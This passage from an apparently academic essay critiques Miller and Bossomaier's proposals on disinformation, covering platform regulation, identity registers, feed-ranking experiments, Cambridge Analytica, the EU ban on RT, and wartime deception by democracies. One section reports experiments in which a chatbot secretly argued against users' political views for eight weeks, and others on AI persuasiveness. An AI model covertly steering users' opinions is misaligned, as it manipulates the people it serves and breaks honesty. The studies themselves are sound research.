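Neither version deals clearly with a politician who, without using bots, tells a lie to five million real followers. Miller and Bossomaier say that platforms have no right to amplify disinformation, so perhaps a platform's own ranking counts as illegitimate amplification. But ranking helps to spread nearly every popular post, so the condition would then protect only obscure ones. If ranking doesn't count, the rule doesn't cover the people who did most to spread the claim that Trump won in 2020. It might be better to make the platform stop recommending the lie to strangers but still let the politician's followers read it.

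### Platforms, governments and readers

Under this plan, the platforms take posts down but don't write the rules, and they or their advertisers pay for the system. The government passes the laws but takes no part in individual decisions. The authority sets the standards, decides on particular posts and publishes its reasons. Users register and are accountable for what they post. Miller adds that people in the media, schools, universities and security agencies share a joint responsibility for resisting propaganda.

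Readers have few duties under Miller's plan, though he wants schools to teach them to reason. Millar (2021), in *Misinformation and the Limits of Individual Responsibility*, argues that readers bear little responsibility for the effect of false posts on their beliefs, because they can't reasonably do much about it. Many use social media to keep in touch with friends, so they can't reasonably be expected to give it up. Reading better newspapers has limited benefits, because corrections usually work only in part and the improvement fades. Stopping to think helps only if readers already know something that conflicts with the claim, and most people know little about election security. Even a claim that people recognise as false seems a little more plausible each time they see it. Millar concludes that education would do some good but is hardly worth the expense, and that reformers should change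 the platforms.

This supports Miller's case for regulation but counts against his hopes for schools and his suggestion to post fact checks next to misleading political content that reaches very large audiences. If Millar is right, someone who reads a misleading claim and then accepts the correction will still be somewhat worse off than if she had seen neither.

Miller assumes, however, that people on social media constantly come across falsehoods. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, cite several studies suggesting that exposure to misleading or untrustworthy material is fairly rare and that most users don't encounter it. If so, much of the harm may fall on a minority, some of whom go looking for such material. *On the Epistemic Blameworthiness of the Consumers of Disinformation* argues that educating blameworthy consumers is promising. Its success may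 depend on the person. A woman who believes a forged news report because her sister shared it has done little wrong. It is harder to excuse a man who shares forty such reports every week, even after friends have shown him that several were forged.

### What happens when researchers change people's feeds

Miller's diagnosis depends on the claim that algorithms show people material that fits their existing views, which isolates them in echo chambers and so hardens their opinions. Researchers can test this by changing what people see.

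The first large tests ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation, and most results came out in 2023. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Another cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 Facebook users. Others limited reshared posts or removed political advertising. None had a detectable effect on polarization. At the time this looked like strong evidence against the echo chamber theory.

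Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer an explanation for those results. For about seven weeks in 2023, they paid American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random, and 4,965 people completed the study. About 1,200 of them had previously used the chronological feed. Within this group, those who switched to the algorithm became 5.5 percentage points more likely than the rest to think the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. They also became 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. Switching other users off the algorithm changed none of these views. Users had started following conservative activists they found through the algorithm, and they kept following them after it was switched off. So an experiment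 that only switches an algorithm off, as the Facebook one did, can miss an effect that has already happened.

The study found no effect in either direction on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Finer changes to the ranking do seem to affect it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment on X in which a browser extension moved posts expressing hostility to the other party up or down in people's feeds. Ten days of this changed the gap in warmth by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

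Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Some kept their normal feeds, and the rest got one of five alternatives. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added stories from 95 credible news outlets. On average the alternatives reduced the gap by about 1.5 degrees. That is small, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a change by the platforms might do more.

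Adding news was one of two alternatives that significantly reduced polarization on their own, which gives some support to Miller's idea of building news organisations into the platforms. But the five alternatives together had no effect on how much people knew about the news, and knowledge is what he most wants to improve. Time spent on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook fell by about 22, so better ranking does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

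This evidence gives less support to the idea of an echo chamber. X's chronological feed shows only accounts that a user already follows, whereas the algorithm adds strangers, and its political effect seems to come from which strangers it adds. Gauthier and colleagues found that it promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional news media. The demotion gives Miller a better reason for concern than the echo chamber does, since he relies on those media to correct falsehoods. These experiments support making platforms disclose how they rank posts, but they provide no evidence for a register of users, because none of them tested bots or anonymity.

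### Anonymity and the Korean experiment

The case for the register is that nobody can hold an unknown person to account. Miller and Bossomaier distinguish anonymity from privacy, to which people do have a basic right. A woman who has refused to appear on a television programme can object if it shows her name and face. But when someone chooses to address 100,000 people about tax policy, Miller and Bossomaier think her fellow citizens have a right to know who she is. Mamak (2026), in *Disinformation and Superspreaders*, goes further and argues for criminal responsibility when people abuse their power to shape what others believe by spreading disinformation. Miller would prosecute only certain lies by public officials, and would mostly just require everyone else with a large audience to identify themselves.

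The naming rule creates an obvious problem for whistleblowers. Miller applies it only "other things being equal", and he exempts dissidents in authoritarian states and one-off scientific, scholarly or literary works. A nurse who reveals dangerous conditions at her hospital could keep her pseudonym while her audience was small. But she would lose it once her audience grew, and her employer can sack her even in a democracy. The *Federalist Papers*, which Hamilton, Madison and Jay published as "Publius", don't seem to fit the exemption for one-off works either, since they were a series of 85 essays on public policy. The exception ought to cover anyone who can show the authority that being named would expose them to retaliation.

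South Korea tried something close to the register. From 2007, large websites had to verify the identity of anyone who posted, although users could still appear under a nickname. By 2009 the rule covered sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Google switched off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube rather than comply. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million people from the Nate and Cyworld services, in a country of about 50 million. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. It found that illegal posts had not fallen significantly and that users had moved to foreign sites.

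Miller's version would avoid some of this. A public authority would hold the documents, so people wouldn't have to give their passports to every website. He also wants other democracies to make their platforms accept only registered users, which would leave fewer places for unregistered users to go. But a single national register would be an even better target for thieves, and it would connect people's names to their political opinions. Miller and Bossomaier say elsewhere in the book that technical protections are typically only as good as the people who apply them, and that governments must justify large databases of personal information as necessary and proportionate. After the Korean experience, it would be hard to show that a national register was necessary.

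### Who controls the authority?

A government that appointed its friends to the authority could use it against critics. As safeguards, Miller proposes that the authority be independent of the government, set its standards after public debate and publish the reasons for each decision. Limiting removal to amplified posts also keeps its power fairly narrow. These are sensible precautions, but somebody still has to appoint the authority's members, and it could pressure platforms by threatening their licences, without ordering any removals.

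Honest members could make mistakes too. The Free Speech Union, a British campaign group, told a parliamentary committee that often only the passage of time separates harmful content from a credible theory. This is a fair objection to rulings on new scientific questions, but it applies much less to a ruling on whether a minister owns shares. The authority should therefore probably keep to claims that public records can settle. It would be much harder to limit the authority's "moral standards" in this way.

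In 2024 Australia came close to passing a milder law, which would have let its media regulator approve or impose codes on how platforms handle seriously harmful misinformation, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global turnover. The codes could not have required platforms to remove posts, except for disinformation that involved inauthentic behaviour such as bots. That is very close to Miller's narrower rule. The bill passed the lower house, but critics said it would make the government an arbiter of truth, and the government dropped it in November because it lacked the votes in the Senate. Careful drafting evidently didn't persuade people who distrusted the whole arrangement. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority* makes a related objection, that forcing platforms to defer to outside institutions won't help users who already distrust those institutions.

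The European Union has gone furthest in practice. Miller and Bossomaier discuss its Digital Services Act as a proposal, but it has applied in full since February 2024. The act requires the largest platforms to explain how their recommendation systems work, give researchers access to data, and assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. They don't have to register their users or remove every false post. The European Commission enforces the act against them, but it is the EU's executive, not the independent authority Miller has in mind.

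In December 2025 the Commission imposed the first fine under the act, €120 million, on X, partly because X sold blue "verified" badges without properly checking who was behind the accounts. The Commission also objected to X's advertising records and to the obstacles X created for researchers. Acting against misleading badges addresses one kind of deception about identity without making anybody show identification. The fine also had diplomatic consequences. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the act, from entering the country. Miller's register would require the American government to go much further and make its own platforms turn away anyone who hadn't registered.

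## Russian messages to foreign voters: targeted persuasion and the ban on Russia Today

Miller thinks a democracy needs more than user registration and platform licensing to protect itself from a hostile foreign state. His main example is Russia, which has tried for years to influence voters in America and Europe. He would ban Russia's state broadcasters, and in some circumstances he would let a democracy spread disinformation of its own.

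### Conflict short of war

Miller describes cognitive warfare as an attempt to change how a whole population thinks, in order to change what people do and weaken their institutions. It is more ambitious than an army's lie about its casualties, which is meant only to make people believe one false thing. It often begins by damaging people's trust in the news media and universities. It also differs from the propaganda of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union promoted its own ideology. A state may now promote extreme left-wing and extreme right-wing views in the same country, because its first aim is to set people against each other. For the same reason, Russian officials who spread anti-vaccine theories to Americans need not believe them.

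Miller usually classes cognitive warfare as conflict short of war. Its harm is mostly psychological or institutional, though he accepts that enough of it could in theory amount to war, for instance if it led to violent insurrections and the collapse of a country's political order. So far it has not killed people on a large scale, taken territory or overthrown a state. It can also form part of a conventional war, as in Ukraine. Classing it as short of war limits what the victim may do in return.

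Some strategists reject the term because they hold that warfare requires violence on both sides. They would call this subversion. Miller concedes most of their point but keeps the term. However, if spreading an opinion can be an act of war, a citizen who sincerely agrees with Russia about NATO starts to look like an enemy. Miller himself notes that it can be hard to tell a foreign operation from ordinary citizens airing ill-informed views.

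### Public speech and private targeting

Miller distinguishes two kinds of speech that reach millions of people. A CNN bulletin is public because everyone watching knows who is speaking and what they said, and knows that the rest of the audience knows it too. The second kind only looks private, as when a campaign builds profiles of voters from their personal data and sends each voter a message chosen to suit people like them. Someone who gets such an email may not realise that millions of others got it too, or that the same source sent it to all of them.

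Miller thinks there is clearly no moral right to do this, and that governments ought to combat it. The 2023 article refers to his earlier work for the argument, but his theory suggests a reason. Suppose a party tells pensioners it will cut student grants to pay for pensions, and tells students it will cut pensions to pay for grants. Either message could pass as ordinary campaigning. Private targeting makes it difficult for voters to compare the messages and notice the contradiction, so it interferes with their right to reason together.

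That supports publishing such messages more than banning them. A union that emails only nurses about nurses' pay deceives nobody. If anyone could look up all the party's advertisements, a journalist would soon find the two promises. European Union rules that took effect in October 2025 require some of this openness. Political advertisements must carry a label that names whoever paid for them, and advertisers face limits on using personal data to target people. Foreign sponsors may not buy political advertisements in the three months before an election.

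### What Cambridge Analytica did

Miller's example of private targeting is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users and closed in 2018 after the press exposed it. He writes that Russia "infamously utilised" the firm to sow discord in US presidential elections.

The evidence that Russia used the firm to divide American voters is weak. Britain's data protection regulator reviewed 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents, and reported its conclusions to Parliament in a letter, ICO (2020). It found no additional evidence of Russian involvement on the servers it obtained from the firm and its parent company. Reports that someone in Russia might have accessed related data were outside its remit, and it had referred them to the National Crime Agency, so the letter doesn't rule out a Russian connection. But such access wouldn't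 show that Russia used the firm to influence voters.

The firm's methods were also more ordinary than its reputation suggested. It had bought huge amounts of commercially available data, mainly about American voters, and combined it with the Facebook data. But it built its models mostly with off-the-shelf tools, and some of its staff worried about its leaders' public claims about their influence. The regulator found no evidence that the firm was involved in the Brexit referendum, beyond some early enquiries about UK Independence Party data.

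None of this clears the firm, despite the International Institute of Communications headline *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020). The regulator said the firm's data practices were poor enough that they would probably have led to further action if it had stayed in business. Miller and Bossomaier first say only that the firm's profiles "could potentially be used" to influence elections, but they later treat its misuse of the data to manipulate voters as fact.

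Miller could have chosen a better example, such as the US special counsel's 2018 charges against the staff of a St Petersburg troll farm for posing as American activists, and against Russian military intelligence officers for hacking the Democrats' emails. But those cases involve fake identities and theft, and would not show that profiling voters gives anyone much power over them. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested this directly with persuasive messages from AI. The messages changed people's attitudes, but they found no evidence that tailoring messages to individuals worked much better than sending everyone the same one.

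### Covert persuasion by chatbot

Miller's worry about covert influence also applies to chatbots, which talk to millions of people in private. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation that openly tried to persuade them.

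After eight weeks, the secret arguments had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI arguing openly persuaded people better than world championship debaters did, apparently because it could produce so much information so quickly. But a chatbot can't make anyone stay in a conversation, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this persuasive power has not appeared outside experiments.

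This is fairly good evidence against the idea that a hidden persuader can change a population's opinions. It is weaker evidence about cognitive warfare as Miller defines it, because a state that wants to divide a country doesn't have to change anyone's mind about economic policy. It can make people angrier about what they already believe, whereas the experiment tested arguments against people's views. A shift of 1 point could also decide a close election, though a foreign state would first have to get a great many people to use its chatbot.

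Miller can add that secret manipulation is wrong even when it fails. But the case for restricting speech depends partly on how much harm the speech does, and on this evidence open persuasion has the larger effect. Russia Today, the state-funded international broadcaster now known as RT, practises open persuasion, because its viewers can easily find out who runs it. Miller therefore needs a separate argument for banning it.

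### The argument for a ban

His argument starts from what he calls socially-directed speech, in which a member of a community publicly addresses the rest of it as a member. A prime minister does this in a national address. So does a mother who goes on television after the police have killed her son and asks people in her city to demonstrate peacefully. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens have a right to address their own political community in this way, though only a few can do it through the mass media at any one time.
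2. Foreigners are not members of that community, so they don't have this right.
3. They might have a weaker right to broadcast to people who are prepared to listen, but nobody is obliged to listen.
4. The right to listen to such broadcasts belongs to the citizens jointly, not to each of them separately. It includes a joint right not to listen.
5. Elected representatives may exercise this joint right for the citizens. So a democratic government may ban a foreign state from the mass media.

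Miller thinks the government has a duty to impose the ban if the foreign state is engaged in cognitive warfare. He agrees with the legal scholar David Sloss that Russian and Chinese state bodies should also lose their social media accounts.

The argument doesn't apply to contact between individuals. Miller thinks a Russian in Moscow may still write to a friend in Chicago about the war, because the basic human right to free speech applies. A government needs specific and weighty reasons to interfere with that right, and a general appeal to national security isn't enough.

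### The willing listener

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which Miller introduces as an assumption. The assumption is somewhat plausible for traditional broadcasting. If a country has only five television channels, giving one to Russia takes it away from somebody else, so it makes sense for citizens to decide together. But when a student in Lyon streams RT to hear how Russia justifies the war, she takes nothing from her neighbours, and they don't have to watch. Miller needs to explain why their unwillingness to listen should determine what she may hear.

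Miller's own defence of free inquiry makes this harder. In 2020 he said that people should be able to reason together whether or not they belong to the same political group. The student is trying to find the truth about a public question, and what the Russian government claims is part of the evidence. Miller could reply that she can read about these claims in *Le Monde* or write to someone in Moscow. That helps, but other people would still choose which parts of the evidence she sees.

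American law leaves voters to choose whether to receive foreign propaganda. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. Miller's ban would go further than that law, because voters couldn't get RT even if they asked for it.

It is also unclear who counts as a foreigner. RT France was a French company with a French broadcasting licence, and it employed French journalists. Miller can say that a French presenter there speaks for the Russian state rather than as a citizen, since he thinks people have narrower rights when they speak in an institutional role. But a French politician she interviews is a citizen addressing other citizens. The ban takes away one of his platforms, though he remains free to say the same things elsewhere.

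### Would the argument let Russia ban the BBC?

Russia blocked the BBC's websites in March 2022. Miller can object, because his argument lets elected representatives act for the citizens, and Russia's rulers weren't freely elected. But this objection works only against dictatorships. In January 2023, India's elected government ordered platforms to block clips of a BBC documentary about the prime minister, Narendra Modi. On Miller's argument, the government seems to have been within its rights. The BBC's independence from the British government makes no difference, because he says that foreign citizens also lack the right to address another country's public. The documentary's accuracy doesn't matter either, because he brings in falsehood and propaganda only to explain why a government might have a *duty* to impose a ban.

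If Russians may not address the American public through the mass media, Americans presumably may not address the Russian public either. This is hard to reconcile with Miller's advice that democracies should systematically send truthful counter-narratives to the population of a hostile state. It is also hard to reconcile with his admiration for the BBC, which he praises partly because its audience is global.

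Perhaps Miller could justify this as self-defence, since he thinks a state under attack may respond in kind. Or he could say that Russians have never jointly refused to listen, because their government doesn't represent them. But they have never jointly agreed to listen either. Individual Russians use software to get round the block and read the BBC. If their individual choices are enough to make the broadcasts acceptable, the student in Lyon should be able to choose RT.

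The argument would be better without the joint right. A democracy could restrict a broadcaster because a hostile government controls it and uses it to support serious wrongdoing. That justification would apply to RT but not the BBC, and the democracy would have to produce evidence that a court could examine.

### The European ban

The EU banned RT on grounds of this kind. On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, banned RT and Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, from broadcasting. Kukava (2022), in *Temporary Prohibition of Broadcasting of RT France in the EU*, lists RT's English, UK, German, French and Spanish services among those covered. The ban applies to cable, satellite, internet providers and video-sharing platforms. The Council said the outlets were under the permanent control of Russia's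 leadership and spread propaganda in support of the invasion. Their staff could still do research and interviews in the EU.

In *RT France v Council*, the EU's General Court (2022), sitting as a Grand Chamber of fifteen judges, dismissed RT France's challenge to the ban in July. According to DW's *European Union court backs ban on Russia's RT* (2022), the court relied on the extraordinary circumstances of the invasion and held that the channel had "actively supported" Russia's policy of aggression. Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022) argue in *RT France v. Council* that the court misapplied European and international law on free expression.

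The Council first imposed the ban until 31 July 2022, but said it should last until Russia ended both its aggression and its propaganda against the EU. It was still renewing the ban at the end of 2025, and by then had added other Russian outlets, including the news agency RIA Novosti. RT France shut down in 2023, after the French authorities froze its bank accounts. It is reasonable to keep the ban for as long as the war lasts, but the propaganda condition is worrying. A government can nearly always find propaganda in a rival's state media, so the ban may never end.

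Even a justified ban affects only the open part of Russia's campaign. The fake activists and hackers don't broadcast under their own names, so there is no licence to suspend. Buzzell (2023) argues in *The Ethics of Cognitive Security* that democracies should generally deal with the causes of their vulnerability to hostile disinformation instead of trying to filter it out. Miller wants democracies to do both, and his case for better schools and news organisations doesn't depend on the ban.

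### When a democracy may lie

In 2020 Miller rejected fighting disinformation with disinformation, partly because he thought it might backfire, though he acknowledged states often do it in wartime. In 2023 he allowed it in some cases, because he thought people defending themselves may respond in kind to their attackers.

In peacetime, Miller would allow a democracy to send false messages only to culpable people, such as officers of the intelligence agency that runs the campaign against it. It could even target them using the profiling he condemns elsewhere. But it should tell the other country's general population the truth. Many civilians support their government's propaganda only in conversation with friends and family, and may believe it because that government has deceived them. Miller thinks lying to them is unnecessary in peacetime and may be counterproductive.

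He relaxes this in a just war, when much more is at stake. Soldiers may not intentionally kill civilians, but he thinks this rule has much less force when the intended harm is a false belief. A democracy might then deceive innocent civilians if the deception meets two conditions:

- **Necessity.** The lie works, and no less harmful method would work as well.
- **Proportionality.** The harm, including the wrong of deceiving people, is not out of proportion to the importance of the military or political aim.

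Miller's example is a false story that makes civilians lose their well-founded confidence that their army can win. A country under invasion might, for instance, plan to tell the invader's population that 40,000 of its soldiers have died, when the true figure is 15,000. The lie is unnecessary if the true figure would turn families against the war just as effectively. Otherwise, the planners still have to consider what might happen to people who repeat the story, who could be arrested, for example. Miller accepts that some deceptions may lead to deaths nobody intended. If the planners intend to get innocent people killed, for example by inciting violence against them, they probably violate the rule that protects civilians, and they share responsibility with the killers.

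These conditions would rule out much of what democracies have done. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to turn people in the Philippines against China's Covid vaccine. The targets were civilians in a friendly country, there was no war, and people could have died from refusing the vaccine.

Wartime lies are harder to judge. The planners decide in secret whether their own lie is necessary, usually under pressure to win. A false casualty figure posted online will also reach the democracy's own citizens within hours, and its journalists must then either repeat it or expose it. Miller classes most covert operations as cases of "dirty hands", which involve a real wrong even when they are justified, and he asks how a democracy can hold accountable the people who carry them out. At a minimum, someone outside the agency, such as a legislative committee,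 should have to approve such a lie in advance.

Other writers think rules like these handicap democracies. In *Dark Pragmatism and the Ethics of Cognitive Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), Niklas Serning, a psychologist and British Army officer, argues that the West loses the information war when it is held to inflexible red lines. He doesn't discuss Miller. He rejects the idea that giving people the facts will change their minds, and wants Western governments to tell stories that move people. He suggests that an emotional appeal may be acceptable if it comes with accurate information, helps people act on values they already hold, doesn't exploit psychological vulnerability for ulterior purposes, and would be defensible if it became public.

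Serning is right that truthful messages can also be moving, and Miller's counter-narratives would probably work better if they were moving. But Serning's conditions on lying are stricter than Miller's. The false casualty figure could pass Miller's tests in a just war, but it would fail Serning's first condition, which requires accuracy. Serning gives governments more freedom in how they treat other people's speech. He would judge hostile messages by the harm they do to Western goals, whether or not they are true, so even an accurate opinion poll from Ukraine could count as harmful information. Miller's standards for removing posts at least protect a true report that embarrasses the government.
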